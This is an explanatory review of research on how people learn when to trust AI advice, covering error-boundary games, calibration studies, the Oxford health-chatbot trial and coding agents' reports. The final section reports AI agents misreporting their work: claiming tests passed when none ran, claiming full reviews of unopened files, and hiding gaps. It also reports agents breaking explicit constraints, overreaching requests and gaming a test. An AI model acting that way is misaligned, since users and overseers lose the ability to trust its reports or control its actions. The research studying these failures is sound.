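Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a simple game in *Beyond Accuracy* to study how people learn an AI's error boundary. Online workers watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, so accepting was again worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Workers could instead press a button that computed the correct answer but earned nothing. The game generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

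Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern in the objects' visible features, such as color, shape and size. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker learned not to trust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money by trusting Marvin on small blue ones, and made several more mistakes before realizing that color didn't matter.

On average, workers came closer to the best possible score with practice. They earned more when one description, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's mistakes than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles". They earned less when the objects had more visible features, which left more patterns to rule out. With the number of features fixed, they earned more when the description named more of them, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific.

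Randomness in Marvin's errors made learning harder. Workers still improved over time in versions of the game where Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and right about all the others. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not, the share of workers choosing the better action stayed close to half.

The payoffs may partly explain this failure. When Marvin was right about 85% of the objects outside the pattern, accepting its answer earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right about them, so workers who stopped accepting its answers lost very little. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not really trying, but this may have removed some who tried and could not learn.

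An error boundary can also look random because the person and the machine have different information. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes their medication, advised by an AI that has the latest measurements. If the AI's mistakes depend on a measurement the doctor doesn't see, its advice may be good for one patient and bad for another, even though the doctor sees no difference between them. More practice will not help the doctor tell the two apart, so differing representations directly cause misplaced trust here.

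### Updates that move the error boundary

A mental model of an error boundary can go out of date when a developer updates the AI. Suppose an update to the AI in the first example makes it right about all ten rare cases, but wrong about eight of a group of ten common cases that it used to get right. It is right about everything else, so it now gets 92 cases right instead of 90. But an operator who still accepts only the common cases will score 50 (82 − 8 × 4), down from 65. An operator who learned the new boundary and abstained only from the group of ten would score 90.

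In an experiment that *Beyond Accuracy* summarizes, Bansal's group found that a more accurate update can indeed reduce a team's performance in this way. They measured an update's compatibility with what users had learned as

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

In the example, this is 82/90, or 91%. A developer can raise compatibility by adding a training penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. The measure doesn't show how easily users can adapt. Eight new mistakes scattered among the common cases would also give 91%, but an operator would find them harder to learn to avoid than eight mistakes in one recognizable group.

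### What people infer from a language model's wording

Operators would have less need to learn an error boundary if each answer came with an accurate estimate of how likely it was to be right. Language models already assign probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use these to calculate a model's internal confidence in an answer, but users normally see only the text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this internal confidence with the confidence that people inferred from the text. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence matched how often the answers were right much better than the participants' estimates did, a difference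 that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On multiple-choice questions, the participants' main error was overestimating how often the models were right.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overconfidence. To cover the full range of internal confidence, the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. Someone with a correct idea of a model's usual accuracy could therefore have seemed overconfident.

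Good calibration is not enough to identify mistakes. An operator who gives every answer in the first example a 90% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but will still accept the wrong answers on the rare cases. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence, but only 59% to 60% for people who read the standard explanations. Question difficulty doesn't easily explain this gap, because the models and the participants faced the same questions.

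Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. People who read long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) distinguished right from wrong answers 54% of the time. People who read only a bare statement, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", did so 57% of the time, but the difference was too small to show a real effect.

People trusted an answer less when the model wrote that it was "not sure" than when it wrote "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers varied this wording regardless of the model's internal confidence, then looked only at the trials in which the two matched. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This analysis only simulated a system whose wording always matches its confidence, since nobody used such a system.

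Yet matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. In Bansal's game, people could decline the AI's advice at no cost, so knowing that an answer was doubtful would have been worth money.

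### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An explanation could help an operator find a flaw in the AI's reasoning, but it is also an argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explanations on 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The AI, GPT-5.1, judged 75% of the cars correctly. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

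| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Advice, separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Explanations produced a small but statistically significant improvement in decisions because people accepted right advice more often. There was no detectable change in how often they rejected wrong advice. The separate assessments did not significantly improve decisions, and they made people reject wrong advice less often. All four groups would have done better by always following the AI, which would have made 75% of their decisions correct.

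The value of greater acceptance depends on how harmful mistakes are. This experiment weighted right and wrong decisions equally. Under a different scoring rule, rejecting advice could count as abstaining, and accepting wrong advice could lose four times as many points as accepting right advice gains. People who saw only the overall advice would then have lost 5.6 points per 100 cars, and people who saw everything would have lost 6.4.

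The separate assessments increased acceptance only when they agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. In everyday life, two sources that agree are often more reliable, so participants may have been applying a sensible rule in an experiment designed so that it would not help. But seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions, although the researchers had expected the greatest benefit in those cases.

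The effect of explanations may also depend on people's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind? (2025)*, people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, text explanations misled people with no experience of AI 73.3% of the time and people with some experience 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did, at 59.0%.

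Giving people evidence they can check seems more promising. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let readers open the analysis behind a chatbot's claims about data. With citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than with no explanation. Incorrect claims also seemed less accurate with citations than with the computer code, perhaps because the steps and results were easier to read. For correct claims, the experiments found no evidence that citations were better than code. The study measured ratings, so it doesn't show whether citations would help people make better decisions.

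*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions trusted the AI less, while those who used its explanations trusted it more. The effects were small, and using the evidence may not have caused the distrust, since people who already distrust an AI have more reason to check the evidence.

### Teaching people about the AI

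Another approach is to tell people where an AI tends to fail. In an earlier study, people who learned about a language model's weaknesses did not answer more questions correctly with its help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argued that this was the wrong measure, because someone may know to avoid the model and still be unable to answer the question. They asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again about the same questions. Eighteen improved at predicting when it would fail. The study had no untaught comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

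The lessons made people better at predicting the model's failures in some subjects and worse in others. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for general facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. People seem to have applied the descriptions they learned to questions that those descriptions did not fit.

Stringham and colleagues propose two numbers for deciding which failure patterns are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the AI's mistakes that fall within a pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones within the pattern. The rare cases in the first example have a coverage of 50% and an error ratio of 1. The reliance threshold can also be written as an error ratio of g/l, or 0.25 in that example, and accepting the AI's answers is worthwhile only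 below it. The researchers used a cutoff of 0.5, which would suit a task where wrong answers lose twice as much as right answers gain.

Better models may leave fewer error patterns to teach people about. In a set of school mathematics problems, five types of problem passed the cutoff for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its mistakes. Only one type passed for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2% of its mistakes. Grouping the problems differently might reveal more patterns. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different error patterns affect teams.

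Practice with an AI can change how people use it without improving the result. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people play a simulated surveillance mission in which they and an AI flew separate aircraft. One group first read a six-page document about the AI, another practiced with it, and a third did neither. The first two groups more often gave the AI the dangerous job of identifying weapons, which made sense because the AI's aircraft could survive more damage. But average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 for those who read the document, 1,295 for those who practiced and 1,275 for the third group. The first two groups also did slightly better on a three-question quiz about the AI's behavior, but the difference was not statistically significant.

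The strategies partly explain the similar scores. Many readers left all the risk to the AI, which protected their own aircraft but meant they missed the bonus for finishing early. People who practiced experimented more, but reported more effort and frustration. The group without preparation also began giving the AI the dangerous job in later rounds, so preparation may mainly have saved time.

People who know how a system works can even be less careful about checking its output. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, showed 48 people a video about an AI writing assistant. Half learned only how to use it, and half also learned how it worked. All then wrote a cover letter while the assistant occasionally offered suggestions with deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. People who knew how it worked accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their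 letters, and their finished letters contained more errors.

This result is tentative because a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite and the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, in the overall quality of their letters, or in how much control they felt they had. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. But the researchers had inserted the mistakes themselves, so knowing how the assistant worked could not have helped anyone predict them.

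### Whether it is enough to know when to rely on a machine

On one view, operators need to know only when to rely on a machine, not how it represents the world. Bansal's game supports this view, because workers earned money from Marvin without knowing anything about how it reached its answers. Technical detail can also be useless in practice. Most participants in the surveillance study found the AI's two formulas for setting priorities too complex to use during the mission.

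This works best when the same kinds of cases recur, the operator can recognize them and quickly learns whether the AI was right, and the AI doesn't change. The operator also needs a reasonable alternative to the AI's answer, which participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments lacked.

The view has a problem with new kinds of cases, because a record of past failures can fit more than one explanation. Suppose a worker has learned that Marvin fails on small circles but not on small squares, and then sees a small triangle for the first time. If Marvin has trouble with small round objects, it should handle the triangle. But it may instead have trouble with anything that fills too little of its camera image. A small circle fills less of the image than a square of the same width, and a triangle fills less still, so Marvin would probably fail on the triangle too. The worker can't tell from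 experience which explanation is right, but could if they knew how Marvin represents objects.

The Patriot operators of 2003 faced a similar problem, because they could not infer from the system's past success how its rules would work among many friendly aircraft. Rismani and colleagues also cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its operating logic were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than those who knew only how to use the controls.

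People who know about AI in general do not necessarily understand a particular system. In the surveillance study, among participants who had read about the AI or practiced with it, those with experience of AI or machine learning averaged 1.45 out of 3 on the quiz, while the others averaged 2.11. The groups were small, but Bowers and colleagues suggest that the experienced participants may have applied assumptions that did not fit this AI.

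If a machine reliably stated its confidence, operators might be able to handle new cases without understanding its representation. Its confidence would have to stay accurate in those cases, and Steyvers and colleagues tested only trivia and standard exam questions. To test more directly whether operators need to understand the representation, researchers could teach one group when an AI fails and another how it works, then give both groups an unfamiliar kind of case. None of the experiments described here did this.

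Operators also face choices other than whether to accept an answer. In the Oxford trial of health chatbots, for example, people first had to decide what to tell the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Knowing that an AI's reports are usually reliable will not help an operator find the one false paragraph in a ten-paragraph report; for that, the operator needs to know what each claim is based on.

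## The Oxford trial of health chatbots

In most of the experiments on AI advice, the AI started with the information it needed. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pain has to supply that information, often without knowing which details matter, and then decide what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each of these handoffs worked.

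The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels were self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could be relevant to each scenario.

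Participants worked through one or two scenarios as if they had the symptoms themselves. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. All participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list. Bean and colleagues registered their plan for the human experiment in advance and collected 600 answers from each group.

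### People did worse than the models they used

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
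| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the models were significantly worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, although the paper's abstract describes them as "no better than the control group". The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, but even its members must have done so less than half the time.

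The chatbots made no significant difference to the level of care people chose. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Machine error could explain much of this result, because the models alone chose the wrong level 44% of the time. But it can't explain why so few people named a relevant condition, since the models alone almost always named one.

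### What people left out and what they didn't keep

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the chatbots mentioned one. The drop between the chatbot's reply and the person's answer was therefore larger than the drop between the scenario and the chatbot's reply.

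To study the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the user asked about stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

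When a user does not mention a symptom to a chatbot, the user may not have it or may have left it out. The silent stall warning on Flight 447 was ambiguous in a similar way, but a chatbot can ask the user. Andrew Bean told the newspaper that users should not necessarily have to write the perfect question, because doctors ask follow-up questions to get the information they need.

The models also made mistakes of their own. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Users could sometimes correct such errors. In a scenario about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user corrected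 it and reached the right conclusion.

The second loss came when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were on the list, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

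The scoring may explain part of this loss. Participants weren't penalized for listing wrong conditions, so one who copied everything the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69% on average without understanding any of it. But the same rule applied to the control group, who did better.

It is also unclear how much of the second loss came from misunderstanding. A participant could have overlooked the right condition, failed to see why it mattered, or understood the suggestion and rejected it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking people what the chatbot had concluded, then what they believed. Someone who answered only the first question correctly would have known the chatbot's conclusion but not accepted it.

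### Two descriptions of the same headache

Two participants who used GPT-4o had the scenario about the student at the cinema, who has a subarachnoid hemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain. The first described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, water and painkillers. It told the user to see a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

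The second participant described the same stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but reported the "worst headache ever" and said it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this participant to go to the emergency room because the cause could be meningitis or a brain hemorrhage. Bean and colleagues point out that only the second participant mentioned the sudden onset, although both had read about it.

To a doctor, a severe headache that starts suddenly is a warning sign of bleeding. The first participant may have left out the timing, like the cinema, because it seemed to be background. The two sides therefore had different ideas of which facts belonged in a description of a headache. GPT-4o did not ask how the pain had started, so it never received the missing detail.

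Differing representations are only part of the explanation. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis even if it starts gradually, so GPT-4o's advice to rest was also a plain error. The word "suddenly" may not have caused the difference between the replies. The second participant also described the pain as the worst ever and asked what to do, and a language model can give different replies to the same message. Sending GPT-4o each message many times, with and without the sudden start, would show how much that detail mattered.

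### Why simulated patients did better

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions or on another model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both and found that neither predicted how well people would do when using the chatbots. On licensing-exam questions about the conditions in the trial's scenarios, the models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer.

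The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the patients. They gave it a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the human participants' rates.

The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on the level of care in one scenario than in another, people using the same model did only about 2 to 3 points better. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's. The simulated patients were much more uniform than the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none.

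The trial did not test why the simulations failed, but there are two likely reasons. Telling a model that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove the knowledge, so the model may still mention the important symptom and recognize the right condition in a list. Repeated runs of one model also vary less than hundreds of people, who differ in what they notice, how they write and how much they trust a chatbot. Hanabi agents had a similar problem, scoring well with copies of themselves but badly with people.

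Evaluators should therefore test a system that has to convey a judgment with the kind of people who will receive it, and measure what those people conclude. Checking only whether the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition would have given a success rate of about 69%, at least twice the share of participants who named one. Evaluators could make the same mistake with a cockpit warning or an AI agent's report on its own work.

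### Objections to the trial

The researchers used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, so the participants were acting out symptoms they did not have. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, told the newspaper that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients might do better than the participants because they have more reason to take care and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. But they might do worse because they have to put their symptoms into words themselves, possibly while frightened or in pain.

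The comparison with the models alone is also somewhat unfair to the participants, because the models received a complete description that doctors had helped write, which no patient would type into a chatbot. It shows that the models had the medical knowledge, but 94.9% is not a realistic target for a conversation, and the control group is a fairer standard.

The most obvious objection to the trial is that its models are old. OpenAI has phased out the version of GPT-4o in the trial and says its current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

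Better models do not necessarily give better advice about where to seek care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in newer ones. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for consumers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reports that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Both tests used written cases, so the errors came from the models, not from patients leaving out information.

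### Chatbots that ask more questions

The simplest remedy for missing information is to have the chatbot ask for it. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) cite a 1975 study of 80 new patients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and interview matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. In July 2026 they tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that begin with a vague message and become more worrying. Without special instructions, 9 of the models' 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Adding a short instruction to ask first about urgent signs reduced this to zero.

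Yet the instruction did not reliably get the models to ask the right question. In one case, a vomiting patient blames food poisoning but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can cause a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. When a simulated patient answered only what the models asked, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Every model recognized the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so the models had the medical knowledge but did not find out that it applied.

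In the same tests, a 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep", meaning alcohol. Without the instruction, OpenAI's model misunderstood this as water and called small sips a good idea. With the instruction, it advised him against drinking alcohol. These were single runs on invented cases, so they show that such misunderstandings can happen but not how often.

A model that asks questions must also be able to use the answers. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it gave a vague answer or suggested general tests even though it already had enough evidence for a diagnosis.

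People seem to like it when a health chatbot asks them for details. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, a Google study by Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and with one trained to ask for details. The first reply contained a specific question in 88% of conversations with the trained version and 8% with the ordinary one. Participants found the trained version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The study measured their opinions, so it doesn't show whether they reached more accurate conclusions.

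In an earlier round of the study, the chatbot placed its questions inside or after long replies, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". In another round, all ten participants replied to a version that asked several questions before giving its answer. The final version put the questions in the main column and its current answer in a separate one.

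### Trials with doctors and medical students

The evidence is mixed on whether trained users do better than laypeople, who may struggle because they don't know which details matter. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. These doctors did not have a layperson's difficulty in describing a case, so the results suggest a problem at the second handoff, where a person must judge the AI's answer and decide how much weight to give it.

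Medical students gained much more from using a language model in one trial. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model diagnosed it correctly, and none of the others did.

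The students may have gained more than the doctors because they knew less about these diseases. Unlike most of the Oxford participants, they also had enough training to describe a case and recognize a plausible answer. But the trials used different models and cases, so comparing them can't show that training made the difference. A trial could test this by giving students and laypeople the same scenarios and chatbot.

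### Whether the gap has narrowed

Newer chatbots have probably reduced the first loss, because they ask more questions and people answer questions that are easy to see. There is less reason to think people have become better at choosing among a chatbot's suggestions. None of the newer chatbot studies described here compared the conclusions of laypeople using a 2026 model with those of a control group, so they can't show whether the overall gap has narrowed.

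A larger trial in China is closer to a replication. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial completed in July 2025, compared a chatbot with ordinary internet search among 6,360 participants. Its results would help show whether the Oxford finding holds for another model and in another country.

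Researchers have started studying real patients, but to answer different questions. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watching the conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to up to six. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, describes an evaluation in which patients were less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services after using an AI symptom checker. Both studies tested AI systems built for medical use, so their results may not apply to someone typing symptoms into a general chatbot at home.

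## Work shared with AI agents over days and weeks

An AI agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on its own. It may work for hours with nobody watching, whereas a person using a chatbot sees every reply and can correct it in the next message. The agent returns changed files, a summary and usually a claim that the task is done. The next day a person, or another agent with no memory of the first session, resumes the work from the written record.

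The receiver has more time than the pilots of Flight 447 had, but must judge unseen work from the agent's own account of it. A mistake in that account can spread to later work that builds on it. Researchers can compare what the agent reported with what it did, because the software that runs an agent usually logs every command and file edit.

### What a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with their actions in 5,851 sessions that developers ran on their own projects. A typical session contained 59 actions, and the final message made four claims about them. On average, the final messages referred to about 9% of the actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the final message alone scored 0.20 out of 1.

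These figures show how much a reader takes on trust, but not that the reports misled anyone, since a summary has to leave things out. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe the agent's original plan instead of its work. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then found the longest series of steps in the report that also appeared, in the same order, in the plan, and divided its length by the length of the report. They did the same for the log and subtracted:

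repair = match with plan − match with log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads it and edits it twice. If it reports reading, editing and testing, the report matches all three steps in the plan but only two of the three in the log. Repair is the difference between those two fractions, here +1/3. Across 2,327 sessions, median repair was zero, but repair tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55).

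Part of that correlation comes from how repair is measured. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so repair can't be positive. The result is consistent with agents describing abandoned plans as if they had followed them, but it is weaker evidence for this than the correlation suggests. Developers were also no more likely to change an agent's code after it departed from its plan, so the departures did no visible harm.

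### False claims of completion

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They separately studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

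Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user wanted updated was still out of date. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the successful health check belonged to an older version. A similar error occurred on the Vincennes, where a reused track number led the crew to a correct reading for a different aircraft.

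Differing representations may explain some of these cases. The first agent could have treated the task as done once it had uploaded the work, while the user considered it done only when the change arrived in the right place. But "All tests pass" is simply a machine error when no test ran, because the statement is false under either party's interpretation.

In a controlled test, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit, and asked them to report what they had covered. The files were short enough for every model to take in, and the researchers planted defects in them for the agents to find. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

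| Outcome | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Agent left files unopened and said so | 13% | 77% |
| Agent left files unopened and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Agent left files unopened and claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |

Agents therefore misled the user, by a false claim or silence, in 80% of the incomplete reviews. The figure ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

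These rates don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and several of the companies have since released newer models. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they contradicted the agents' own records.

Many agents can pass parts of a job to other agents, which adds another handoff. In a further 1,200 runs, six of the models were more likely to open every file when they were required to do this. Yet when a review was still incomplete, the final report hid the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, possibly because the main agent repeats what its helpers told it. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on such claims without checking them.

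They suspect that training rewards the appearance of success, because a grader may prefer a confident summary to an honest account of partial work. They did not test this, though OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents built or improved other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A person with little time should therefore check claims of success first.

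Problems also occur outside programming. For *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts audited agents' data analysis reports, including 40 decision points where the agent should have stopped because the evidence was invalid. They estimated that the reports relied on the invalid evidence at 47% of such points (margin 31% to 61%).

A model can catch many of the false claims in a report if it also has the log. Yang and colleagues gave the model GPT-6 Astra each report, the log and a guide to the common types of false claim. It flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The team labeled the claims itself, so an independent test would be more convincing.

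Such checks depend on an accurate log. Smyth and colleagues describe an investigation by the evaluator METR into agents that hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

### Instructions that agents read too broadly

Misunderstanding also runs the other way, when a person hands work to an agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to or corrected what an agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, some of which involved more than one problem:

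| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit constraint | 38% |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Agent reported its own work inaccurately | 23% |
| Agent went beyond the request | 10% |

In the last group, agents often took a question about the code as permission to change it. Someone who asks "Why does this page load slowly?" may want an explanation or may be hinting that the page should be fixed, and a colleague would usually know which. Other agents took a narrow task as permission to add features or restructure the project.

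Differing interpretations explain some of these problems better than others. In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's wishes, the developer had left something important out of the request. For example, one agent, asked to split a list into pages, built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. But when agents broke explicit constraints, Tang and colleagues attributed 74% of the episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. A clearer request would probably not have prevented those failures.

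About 90% of episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and just 11 caused harm that was hard to reverse. However, the study could not count mistakes that nobody noticed. When the chat showed a problem being fixed, the developer nearly always had to point it out. Problems became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports and broken constraints made up a growing share of them.

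People rarely list everything an agent must leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats the resulting risk as an authorization problem, because an agent can complete a task competently and still do something its user never approved. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) traces overreach to harmless instructions that leave the agent to decide whether to act, on what, and how far to go.

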